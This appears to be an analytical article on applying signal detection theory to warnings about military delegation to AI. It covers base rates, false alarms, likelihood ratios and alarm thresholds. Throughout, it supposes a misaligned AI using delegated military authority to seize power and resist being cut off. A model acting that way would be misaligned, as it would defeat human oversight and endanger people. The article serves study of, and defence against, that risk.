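# Signal detection trade-offs in alarms about growing military AI autonomy

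## What the alarm is meant to detect and how it can be wrong

Armed forces delegate to an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they let it carry out, recommend or decide something that people used to handle. Most of this delegation, such as scheduling repairs, sorting drone footage and planning supply runs, attracts little notice. Some AI safety researchers worry that a future system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users do not share, and that it could use powers people had given it to take control from them and keep it. A small part of military delegation may matter for this reason, because military powers would clearly help such a system take control.

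Anyone who wants to warn of that danger has to pick a few decisions out of many similar ones, and will sometimes choose wrongly. Signal detection theory, a body of statistics and psychology about decisions based on noisy evidence, has precise terms for these errors. Little published work applies it to military delegation, so the application below and several of its terms are working proposals.

### Delegation and the position of the human

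Militaries now use AI in a wide range of work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists command and control, intelligence, autonomy in drones and cybersecurity, logistics, training and organizational support. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes an older use, a tool for planning the movement of personnel and supplies that the US military put to use in the 1990s. It also cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023.

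The alarm evaluates individual delegation steps, which are observable decisions that each give an AI system more authority or a larger role in military action. A step might be a contract, a change of doctrine, or an order that lets a system act without a permission it used to need.

Public argument about such steps is usually about a person's role in "the loop", the process by which a system reaches a decision and acts on it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch set out the common definitions for weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets but delivers force only on a human command. The Patriot anti-missile system, for example, can select targets by itself, but a person must press a "Confirm" button before it engages, according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks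 targets while supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. The report also treats the human as effectively out of the loop if supervision is very limited.

These positions are harder to apply than they sound. The handbook *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of it for the guidance. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the same problem with the unmanned aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. The pilot "calls plays" and the aircraft works out the rest. Some would put that pilot on the loop, while a former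 NATO secretary general regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, concludes that the Pentagon should drop the idiom and ask how far people keep control of the whole process.

The loop poses a further problem for an alarm about takeover because it normally describes a single engagement, and a person can approve every engagement while losing control of the rules that govern them. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* separates the "policy loop", where someone defines the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop". An officer who confirms each shot under targeting rules that an AI system wrote and can revise is in the firing loop but not the policy loop.

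### Takeover-relevant delegation

A takeover-relevant delegation is a delegation step that would materially help a misaligned AI seize or keep control against human resistance. A step can qualify even if the system receiving the authority is not actually misaligned. One way to apply the definition is to imagine that the system is misaligned, and that people discover this and try to take the authority back. The step qualifies if it would give the system noticeably more force to use against them or make the system noticeably harder to cut off. All other steps are routine autonomy growth, including those that are dangerous for other reasons.

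A weapon that selects its own targets, the danger people most often have in mind, may be nearly useless for a takeover. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) says such weapons select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs" and argues that they infringe human rights. That objection may be entirely right even about a weapon that poses little takeover risk. For example, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles without human approval can hit only what comes near the ship, and the crew can cut its power. A much better candidate for an alarm would be a hypothetical planning system with permission to reassign drones, sensors and radio links across a whole region until someone withdraws the permission, even though a person might still approve each strike.

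Accidents are also separate from what the alarm is meant to detect. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe how poor data can lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes, and how rapid AI-enabled decisions can end in miscalculation and unintended escalation. Such harm can occur even if the system has no aims of its own, and it can be terrible without shifting any lasting control from people to a machine. The reverse case is perhaps harder for a watcher to handle. A takeover-relevant step may go years without an accident because the system does its job well, and people may then cite that record as a reason to give the system more control.

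A takeover-relevant step can lead to a takeover only if the system is also misaligned, able to plan and act on a large scale, and in a position where it expects to win. Most such steps might therefore never lead to one. An alarm that goes off at such a step is correct even if nothing bad follows, just as a fire inspector is correct about a blocked exit even if the building never burns.

"Materially" is open to dispute, and it would help watchers to debate its meaning early. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) recalls a planning session at which US officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of coming war. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began. Agreeing on a sign of AI takeover may be even harder, because there are many past wars to study but no past takeovers.

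### Four outcomes and three rates

A watcher either raises the alarm about a delegation step or does not, and the step is either takeover-relevant or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The examples in the table concern warnings of attack, where the right answer is now known. Copple describes the hit, the miss and the correct silence, and the false alarm comes from the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*.

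| Outcome | For a delegation step | An example from military warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Takeover-relevant, and the alarm goes off | American and British intelligence warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before the invasion of February 2022 |
| Miss | Takeover-relevant, and no alarm | Israel read Egypt's preparations in October 1973 as an exercise and began to call up reserves only on the morning of the attack |
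| False alarm | Routine, and the alarm goes off | In the Cold War a "responsive" nuclear launch, with no attack to respond to, came close; a Russian officer declined to go along |
| Correct silence | Routine, and no alarm | In the years before 1973 Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israel rightly did not treat them as war |

The two Egyptian entries are related. According to Copple, Egypt ran the exercises partly to accustom Israeli analysts to troops near the canal. Each time the analysts correctly raised no alarm, the next surge looked more ordinary. Meanwhile, Israeli intelligence was watching Egyptian airfields because it expected any war to start with a bombing campaign, but Egypt had decided to start with a ground crossing.

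Counting the outcomes over many steps yields the rates that describe a watcher:

- hit rate (or sensitivity) = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
- specificity = correct silences ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) = 1 − false-alarm rate

The hit rate is calculated only from takeover-relevant steps, and the false-alarm rate and specificity only from routine ones. A watcher needs both kinds of figure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why with a memory test. Someone who studies 25 faces, is later shown the same 25, and says they recognize every one gets a perfect score, but so would a person with no memory who says yes to everything. The test can distinguish the two only if it also includes new faces. Likewise, an analyst who warned about the one contract that mattered has shown very little until somebody counts the harmless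 contracts he also warned about.

The same article compares two people who take the improved test, with 25 old and 25 new faces. One recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognizes 98% but wrongly claims 50%. Averaged over both kinds of face, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory. Detection theory measures how well an observer separates the two kinds by a quantity written d′:

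d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The result is about 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first person and about 2 − 0 = 2 for the second. On the theory's simplest assumption, that old and new faces produce bell curves of equal width, the two people have equally good memories. They differ in their threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they say yes.

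In disputes about military AI, an alarmed observer and a relaxed one may read the evidence equally well and differ only in how much of it they require before raising an alarm. Lowering that threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. To improve one rate without worsening the other, an observer needs evidence that better distinguishes takeover-relevant steps from other steps. The share of alarms that are correct depends on both rates and on how rare takeover-relevant steps are.

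The analogy with a memory test is weak in one respect. The experimenter knows which faces are old, but nobody has a list of which delegation steps are takeover-relevant. Even a peaceful century would not supply one, because the definition depends on what a step would make possible. A real watcher's hit rate could at best be scored against the considered judgment of experts, who may share the watcher's blind spots, so any current figure for it is only an illustration.

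### From radar to Pearl Harbor

Signal detection theory took its modern form in the early 1950s. Acoustics Today (2021) places its origin in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector and Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. A radar operator deciding whether a blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft faces the same kind of problem as a subject in a hearing experiment deciding whether there was a tone in the hiss. Earlier experimenters had measured a person's sensitivity by hits and used false alarms for rough corrections, but the Michigan group combined the two from the start. David Green and John Swets gave the standard account in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and medicine later adopted the same methods to judge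 diagnostic tests.

By then the vocabulary had reached the study of surprise attack. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, published *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* in 1962. The Pentagon had at first classified it, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019). Its chapters have titles such as "Signals for Honolulu" and "Noise in Honolulu". She used "signal" to mean a piece of evidence that points to the coming danger, and "noise" to mean the mass of evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor* summarizes her as finding that the United States had enough signals in 1941 but too much noise. The signals looked plain only afterwards, and at the time good evidence also supported the wrong readings.

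The most famous signal before the attack on Pearl Harbor came from radar. At 7:02 that morning, Copple writes, radar on Oahu picked up a large group of aircraft about an hour away. The lieutenant on duty took them for American B-17 bombers due from the mainland, told the operators to disregard them, and did not radio the aircraft to check. The radar had worked, but the lieutenant misread what it showed. Copple draws on the strategist Thomas Mahnken to describe the steps at which a warning can fail: someone must collect the evidence, analysts must read it correctly, decision-makers must choose to act, and the action must be the right one. Warnings about military AI can fail at the same steps. Spotting every dangerous contract is of no use if the warnings go to an office that cannot stop the contracts.

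Wohlstetter did not calculate hit rates, and her case was one attack on one morning. Her later idea of a "slow Pearl Harbor", in which changes that each seem innocent when they happen add up to a disaster, is closer to the growth of military autonomy. She thought that even hindsight might not be clear after each small change. This is a difficulty for an alarm that judges one step at a time, because ten steps that each fall short of "material" help may together amount to a good deal. A watcher can reduce the problem by judging each step along with the authority a system already holds, but that requires a record of earlier steps, which outsiders seldom have in full.

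### Who watches, and what an alarm asks for

Legislatures have the most formal power of any watcher, since they can call witnesses and withhold money. At a US Senate hearing in February 2020, quoted by DiNapoli, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, said that the armed forces had to "get away from" the human in the loop and move to a human on the loop to decide fast enough. A legislature could hardly expect more open notice of future delegation. Intelligence services watch foreign forces and can see some of what governments hide. Rival states have their own reasons to look, and independent researchers work mainly from the public record.

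That record consists of doctrine, directives, rules of engagement, budgets, contracts, testimony and press reports. Much of it is noise in Wohlstetter's sense. In 2021 a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Three years later the Pentagon's chief AI officer doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. The two statements may not conflict, since the officials were talking about different systems and different loops. In Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), a frequent conference speaker complains that defence officials keep telling audiences that policy will always require a human in the loop, when US policy has never required it. Written directives and contract terms are probably better evidence than spoken assurances, although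 many of them are secret.

An alarm is a request for someone to act, and the request can be small. A researcher might ask a ministry to publish the terms on which a system may act. A rival government might ask for an explanation under the confidence-building measures that Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend. A legislature could open an inquiry, attach an expiry date to a permission, require a means of cutting the system off that does not depend on the system itself, or suspend deployment until it has answers. The largest request is to halt the program. For slow Pearl Harbors, Wohlstetter advised taking small changes seriously and answering them with "proportionate counter-moves". *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* considers an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must decide whether to warn now or wait for more evidence. Someone watching military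 AI faces the same decision, and can reasonably ask for an inquiry on evidence far too thin to justify a halt.

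## Why rare danger amid common automation produces mostly false alarms

How much to trust an alarm about military AI depends on its predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. That share depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all delegation steps that are takeover-relevant. If the base rate is very low, most alarms will be false even when the watcher is good at telling dangerous steps from routine ones.

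### From hit rate to predictive value

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, converts the chance of an alarm given a dangerous step into the chance of a dangerous step given an alarm. Takeover-relevant steps that set off the alarm make up a share of all steps equal to base rate × hit rate. Routine steps that set it off make up a share equal to (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate. The predictive value is the correct alarms divided by all the alarms:

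predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose 2 of 1,000 delegation steps are takeover-relevant and the watcher's hit rate is 90%. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. On average, the watcher catches 1.8 of the 2 dangerous steps. The false-alarm rate determines how many of the 998 routine steps also set off the alarm.

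| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 99.8 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 10.0 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |

When only 2 in 1,000 steps are dangerous and the rest are routine, more than 98% of a watcher's alarms are false even if the watcher judges 90% of each kind correctly. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% still leaves about five in six alarms false. Catching every dangerous step as well would raise the share of correct alarms only from 15% to 17%, because there are so few dangerous steps compared with routine ones.

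By contrast, the watcher is nearly always right when staying silent. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about 1 in 4,500 of the steps the watcher lets pass is takeover-relevant. That is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who never raised an alarm would be right on 998 of every 1,000 steps.

### The same result in odds

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before anyone examines a step, the odds that it is takeover-relevant are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. An alarm multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the alarm goes off for takeover-relevant steps than for routine ones:

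odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

If the odds of danger before an alarm are 1 to 499, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% give a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the odds to 9 to 499. The alarm is then right 1.8% of the time. With the same hit rate, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a ratio of 90, and the alarm is right 15% of the time. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives a ratio of 900, and the alarm is right 64% of the time. An alarm needs a likelihood ratio of 499 to be right half the time.

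Any single piece of evidence works the same way. If a contract term appeared in 60% of takeover-relevant steps and 3% of routine ones, its likelihood ratio would be 20, which most people would call strong evidence. But a step with that term would still have only about a 4% chance of being takeover-relevant, because such steps are so rare. Combining several pieces of evidence can give a much larger ratio, since their likelihood ratios can be multiplied if the pieces are independent both among takeover-relevant steps and among routine ones.

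Analysts can also interpret evidence the same way and still disagree about the danger. Two analysts may agree that the contract term has a likelihood ratio of 20. If one believes that 1 step in 10 is takeover-relevant, she will put the chance for this contract at 69%. If the other believes that 1 in 10,000 is, he will put it at 0.2%. Arguing further about the contract will not settle the matter, because they differ on how common takeover-relevant steps are in general.

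### Psychological tests and computer intrusions

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than clinicians could make from the base rates alone. This standard is hard to meet when the condition is rare. In the example above, a watcher who never raises an alarm makes 2 errors in 1,000 steps. A watcher with a false-alarm rate of 10% makes about 100, and one with a rate of 1% makes about 10. Only the watcher with a rate of 0.1% does better than one who never raises an alarm, with 1.2 errors. Raising alarms reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the alarms are correct. This standard treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept where a miss could mean a takeover, so it cannot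 by itself determine where a watcher should set the threshold.

Dangerous events are rarer still in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the effect of this rarity with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

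Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would give a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But if its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct even with perfect detection. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and less by how well it recognizes intrusions.

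He also compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors, and several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Detectors that looked for known attack patterns sometimes came close to the requirement, while those that flagged anything unusual fell well short. The armed forces are adopting AI so fast that many harmless steps are the first of their kind, and a detector that flags the unusual would flag these too. People watching military AI may still favor this method because there has been no past takeover from which to learn a pattern.

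The comparison with computer security is too pessimistic about the number of alarms. A thousand delegation steps a year with 100 false alarms would mean about two alarms a week, and a small office could investigate each one. An alarm that is right 2% of the time might therefore justify a letter asking for the terms of a contract, though it would be a poor reason to halt a program. Axelsson doubted that low volume would be enough, because he expected an officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to them. Someone monitoring military AI might similarly log a weak alarm and wait for further evidence about the same system.

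### How common routine growth is

The best recent count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. By February 2026, the Department of Defense had reported 378 AI "use cases", meaning specific scenarios in which it employs AI. One is Maven, a project begun in 2017 that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The cases GAO examined also included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

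The 378 figure counts use cases, not delegation steps. One use case may involve dozens of steps as a system gains users, data and permissions, while another may go a year without any. The count may also omit important projects. An earlier GAO review found that the department's inventory of AI activities excluded classified ones, where a watcher might most expect to find consequential delegations.

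GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected use cases. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that a majority had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the department's six tenets for responsible AI. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reported that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment.

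Any of these answers might prompt a worried outsider to raise an alarm. But if all ten projects are routine, which is the most likely case at any low base rate, an alarm that went off whenever a team had identified operational risks would have a false-alarm rate of 60%. Its hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1.7. With a base rate of 2 in 1,000, at most 1 alarm in 300 would be correct. An alarm based on uncertainty about monitoring would have a likelihood ratio of at most 3.3, so at most 1 in 150 would be correct. Ten hand-picked projects are far too few to estimate these rates reliably, and KJZZ notes that some were at an early stage. Still, a shortcoming found in about a third or more of ordinary projects cannot reliably indicate a rare danger. An identified risk might even be reassuring, since a team usually has to look for risks to find any.

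GAO also found weaknesses in the department's central oversight. The department's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan were incomplete that April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These weaknesses are good reasons to worry about military AI in general, but they affect harmless projects as much as dangerous ones. Their likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and they do little to help a watcher tell the two kinds of project apart.

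Much official rhetoric also does not indicate which particular steps are dangerous. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the security risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department's AI strategy that month called for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. An observer may reasonably conclude from such statements that the whole department has become less cautious, and assume a slightly higher base rate of danger for every step it takes.

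### A new command for autonomous warfare

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command shows how much information a watcher can be asked to process at once. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a command under a four-star officer to build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed forces. The US military has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Despite that headline, the command did not yet exist, and more than two weeks later, Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's briefing, described it as still "a concept". Project Agincourt is the team Hegseth set up to create the command.

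A memo from the project's leaders on November 30 set a deadline of October 1, 2027 for the command's initial operating capability. The leaders also wrote that if Congress did not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A crude search for the words "autonomous", "delegate" and "authority" would flag this memo, but the authority in question is legal power that one human official would pass to others. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, while Greenberg Traurig says the president may create one under existing law but that its planned budget and buying powers may need new legislation. Resolving this important constitutional question would reveal very little about what any AI system is allowed to do.

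Reorganization could also matter for takeover less directly, because a command meant to bring scattered drone efforts under one headquarters might later make it easier to give one AI system reach over many of them. That is speculation so far, and the steps that have followed look more ordinary. On October 1 the acting secretary of the army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, resupply boats, systems for breaching obstacles, reconnaissance systems, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Each effort will probably generate many contracts, tests and permissions. Some of these will be dangerous to enemy soldiers or civilians, but very few, if any, are likely to help a misaligned AI hold power against people trying to remove it.

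There is little data for measuring this growth over a longer period. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), predates the spread of large language models. The more recent *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), by researchers at Royal Holloway and the University of Southern Denmark, covers only a sample of 24 loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area before striking a target. It relies on open sources such as manufacturers' brochures and press releases. Even a complete inventory of weapons would miss many delegation steps, because an army can give an existing weapon wider permission to act.

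### Which steps to count

Nobody knows the base rate of takeover-relevant delegation, and 2 in 1,000 is only a convenient guess. The table shows how the share of correct alarms changes under other guesses, with the hit rate still at 90%.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 15% | 64% |
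| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If 1 step in 10 were takeover-relevant, even a crude alarm would be right half the times it went off, and the argument from rarity would be much weaker. Someone who sets a low bar for "material" help to a misaligned AI might well reach about that figure. The claim that most alarms will be false therefore depends on a judgment about what counts as dangerous, as well as on arithmetic.

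It also depends on what counts as one step. Axelsson called this the unit-of-analysis problem, and he had to decide that ten audit records made one event. The army's October order could count as one step, as six, or as hundreds if every resulting contract and permission counts separately. Those hundreds would not be independent. If a watcher flagged all of them because of one misjudgment about shared software, the watcher would have made only one mistake.

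Counting trivial steps can also make a watcher seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the watcher with a false-alarm rate of 1% adds 9,000 trivial steps to the list, such as updates to payroll software, and raises no alarm about any of them. The false-alarm rate falls to about 0.1%, but the base rate also falls tenfold, and the watcher still raises the same 10 false alarms for every 1.8 correct ones. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the steps it covers. Axelsson advised judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, instead of the number of false alarms that could occur. Watchers of military AI could follow his advice by reporting how many alarms they raised in a year and how many they still consider correct.

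An analyst might narrow the class by ignoring logistics and maintenance and counting only steps that affect weapons or command. If that leaves 100 steps, including both dangerous ones, the starting odds that a step is dangerous improve from 1:499 to 1:49. But the analyst has in effect already used the type of work as evidence, and would be counting it twice by using it again to judge a step. The remaining routine steps are also likely to be harder to tell from dangerous ones, so a false-alarm rate measured on the full list would be too low for the short one. Narrowing is still worthwhile if it saves time and the excluded work is harmless, but a logistics planning system that controls fuel and transport across a region might not be harmless.

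### What forecasts of catastrophe can contribute

Expert surveys are one possible source for the base rate, but their estimates differ. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median answer was 5%, and 10% for a version of the question about humans being unable to control advanced AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%.

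Using any of these numbers as a base rate would be a serious mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a base rate of 5% would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to 83%. But the researchers' 5% is the chance of one outcome for the whole world, whereas the base rate is a share of many separate decisions. The survey figure also includes catastrophes that don't involve armed forces.

The share of delegation steps that would greatly help a misaligned AI and the chance of a takeover can even move in opposite directions. In one hypothetical world, 200 of every 1,000 steps would greatly help a misaligned AI, but developers are so good at preventing misalignment that the chance of a takeover is 0.1%. In another, only 2 of every 1,000 steps would help, but the systems that receive the authority are probably misaligned and very capable, and the chance of a takeover is 30%. The first world is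 much safer, even though it has a hundred times as many dangerous steps.

Forecasts can help a watcher judge how harmful a miss would be, and so where to set the alarm's threshold. A forecaster who expects a takeover through military power must also expect at least a few takeover-relevant steps, but a handful among many thousands would be enough. A survey designed to estimate the base rate would be more useful. It could describe real delegation steps to experts and ask which ones are takeover-relevant. Their answers would give a rough estimate, and the spread among them would show how uncertain it is.

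### Learning from a record with no confirmed case

Nobody has confirmed a case in which military delegation helped a misaligned AI take lasting control, and there is no agreed list of dangerous steps. Researchers can therefore use old programs to estimate how often an alarm would have gone off falsely, but not how often it would have caught the real danger.

In principle, a researcher can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly simply by writing down a rule for raising the alarm, applying it to a large set of past steps, and treating every alarm as false. A few of those steps may really have been takeover-relevant, which hardly affects the estimate for a crude rule but matters more for a precise one. In the example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule would produce 2.8 alarms in 1,000 steps, of which 1.8 would be correct. A researcher who called them all false would estimate the rate at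 0.28%, almost three times the true rate.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is low also takes a lot of data. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If a rule raised no alarms about the Pentagon's 378 reported use cases, and all of them were routine, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.8%. At that rate, with a hit rate of 90% and a base rate of 2 in 1,000, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 routine cases with no false alarms.

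Old cases may also be a poor guide to new ones. When researchers tested intrusion detectors on unfamiliar attacks, false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that this was because the researchers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic, so the tests included no unfamiliar harmless activity. Military AI produces plenty of such activity, so a rule that performs well on the drone programs of the 2010s might raise many false alarms about agentic planning software that is new but harmless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that researchers should analyze false positives as deeply as true ones. That seems particularly sensible here, because false alarms are the only errors that watchers can study in any number.

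The closest substitute for measuring the hit rate directly is to test watchers on invented dangerous cases. Experts could write descriptions of takeover-relevant steps, mix them with real records, and count how many a watcher finds. In the intrusion tests, researchers similarly inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. Detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors, so a good score on invented cases may overstate the hit rate for real ones.

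The long record of military automation without a takeover attempt is also weak evidence that the base rate is low. Suppose an older system, with little ability to plan, had a 1% chance of exploiting a takeover-relevant permission. The system would leave the permission unexploited 99% of the time if it was dangerous and 100% of the time if it was not, so the lack of exploitation is little evidence that the permission was safe. Even if experts reviewed 1,000 past steps and judged none takeover-relevant, the true rate could still be 2 in 1,000, because a random sample of 1,000 would then contain no dangerous step about one time in seven.

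The base rate may also change. As models improve, a permission that once helped a misaligned system only a little might help it a great deal, and more of the steps armed forces take could become takeover-relevant. If the rate doubled three times, from 0.2% to 1.6%, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 15% to 59% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with no improvement in the watcher's skill. A watcher who kept using the old rate would then dismiss alarms that were more likely right than wrong.

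Growth in routine automation, by contrast, lowers the share of alarms that are correct. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more audit data without a matching increase in intrusions, and military AI might follow the same course. If the number of takeover-relevant steps tripled from 2 to 6 while the total number of steps grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of correct alarms would drop from 15% to about 5%. A watcher who saw a growing share of alarms prove false might conclude that the danger was fading, even though the number of dangerous steps had tripled.

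## Where to set the threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

If takeover-relevant steps are rare, most alarms about them will be false, even if the watcher is skilled. The watcher may still be right to raise that many alarms, because one miss may do more harm than many false alarms. How much evidence to require before raising an alarm depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

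### Better evidence and lower thresholds

In 2011 the National Academies listed signal detection theory among the methods that US intelligence agencies had neglected. McClelland's *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (2011) used a graph called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to show those agencies how the theory separates the quality of the evidence from the threshold.

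The graph shows the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. A watcher who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, which produces a diagonal line. A watcher with useful evidence has a curve above the diagonal, running from the bottom left corner, where the watcher never raises an alarm, to the top right, where the watcher always does. Each point on the curve is one possible threshold.

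A watcher with a d′ of 2, the same as both people in the memory test, might catch 50% of takeover-relevant steps and flag 2% of routine ones at a strict threshold. A looser threshold would catch 84% and flag 16%, and a very loose one would catch 98% and flag 50%. The watcher is equally perceptive at all three thresholds. The first loosening raises hits by 34 percentage points and false alarms by 14. The second raises hits by only 14 points and false alarms by 34.

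Better evidence raises the whole curve. With a d′ of 3, the watcher could catch 84% of dangerous steps while still flagging only 2% of routine ones. The area under the curve, a common summary of it, equals the chance that a randomly chosen takeover-relevant step looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen routine one. That chance is 50% for someone who guesses and about 92% for a watcher with a d′ of 2.

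A legislature that wins access to the terms of secret contracts may detect more real increases in military AI autonomy without raising more false alarms. If it only told its staff to be more vigilant, they would detect more real increases but also raise more false alarms.

### The rule for the best threshold

Suppose that, after looking at the evidence, a watcher puts the chance that a step is takeover-relevant at P. Staying silent risks a miss, with probability P. Raising the alarm risks a false alarm, with probability 1 − P. The alarm is worth raising when its expected cost is lower:

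P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranged, this means that the odds of danger, P ÷ (1 − P), must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by its likelihood ratio. If p is the base rate, the watcher should raise the alarm when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

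The table applies the rule to a base rate of 2 in 1,000. The last two columns assume a watcher with a d′ of 2, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio required | Chance of danger required | Hit rate | False alarms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 44% | 16 |
| 499 | 1 | 0.2% | 84% | 158 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01% | 99% | 690 |

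If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy raises about 18 false alarms for every correct one and misses more than half of the dangerous steps. Its misses and false alarms together are as bad as about 72 false alarms, compared with 100 for never raising an alarm.

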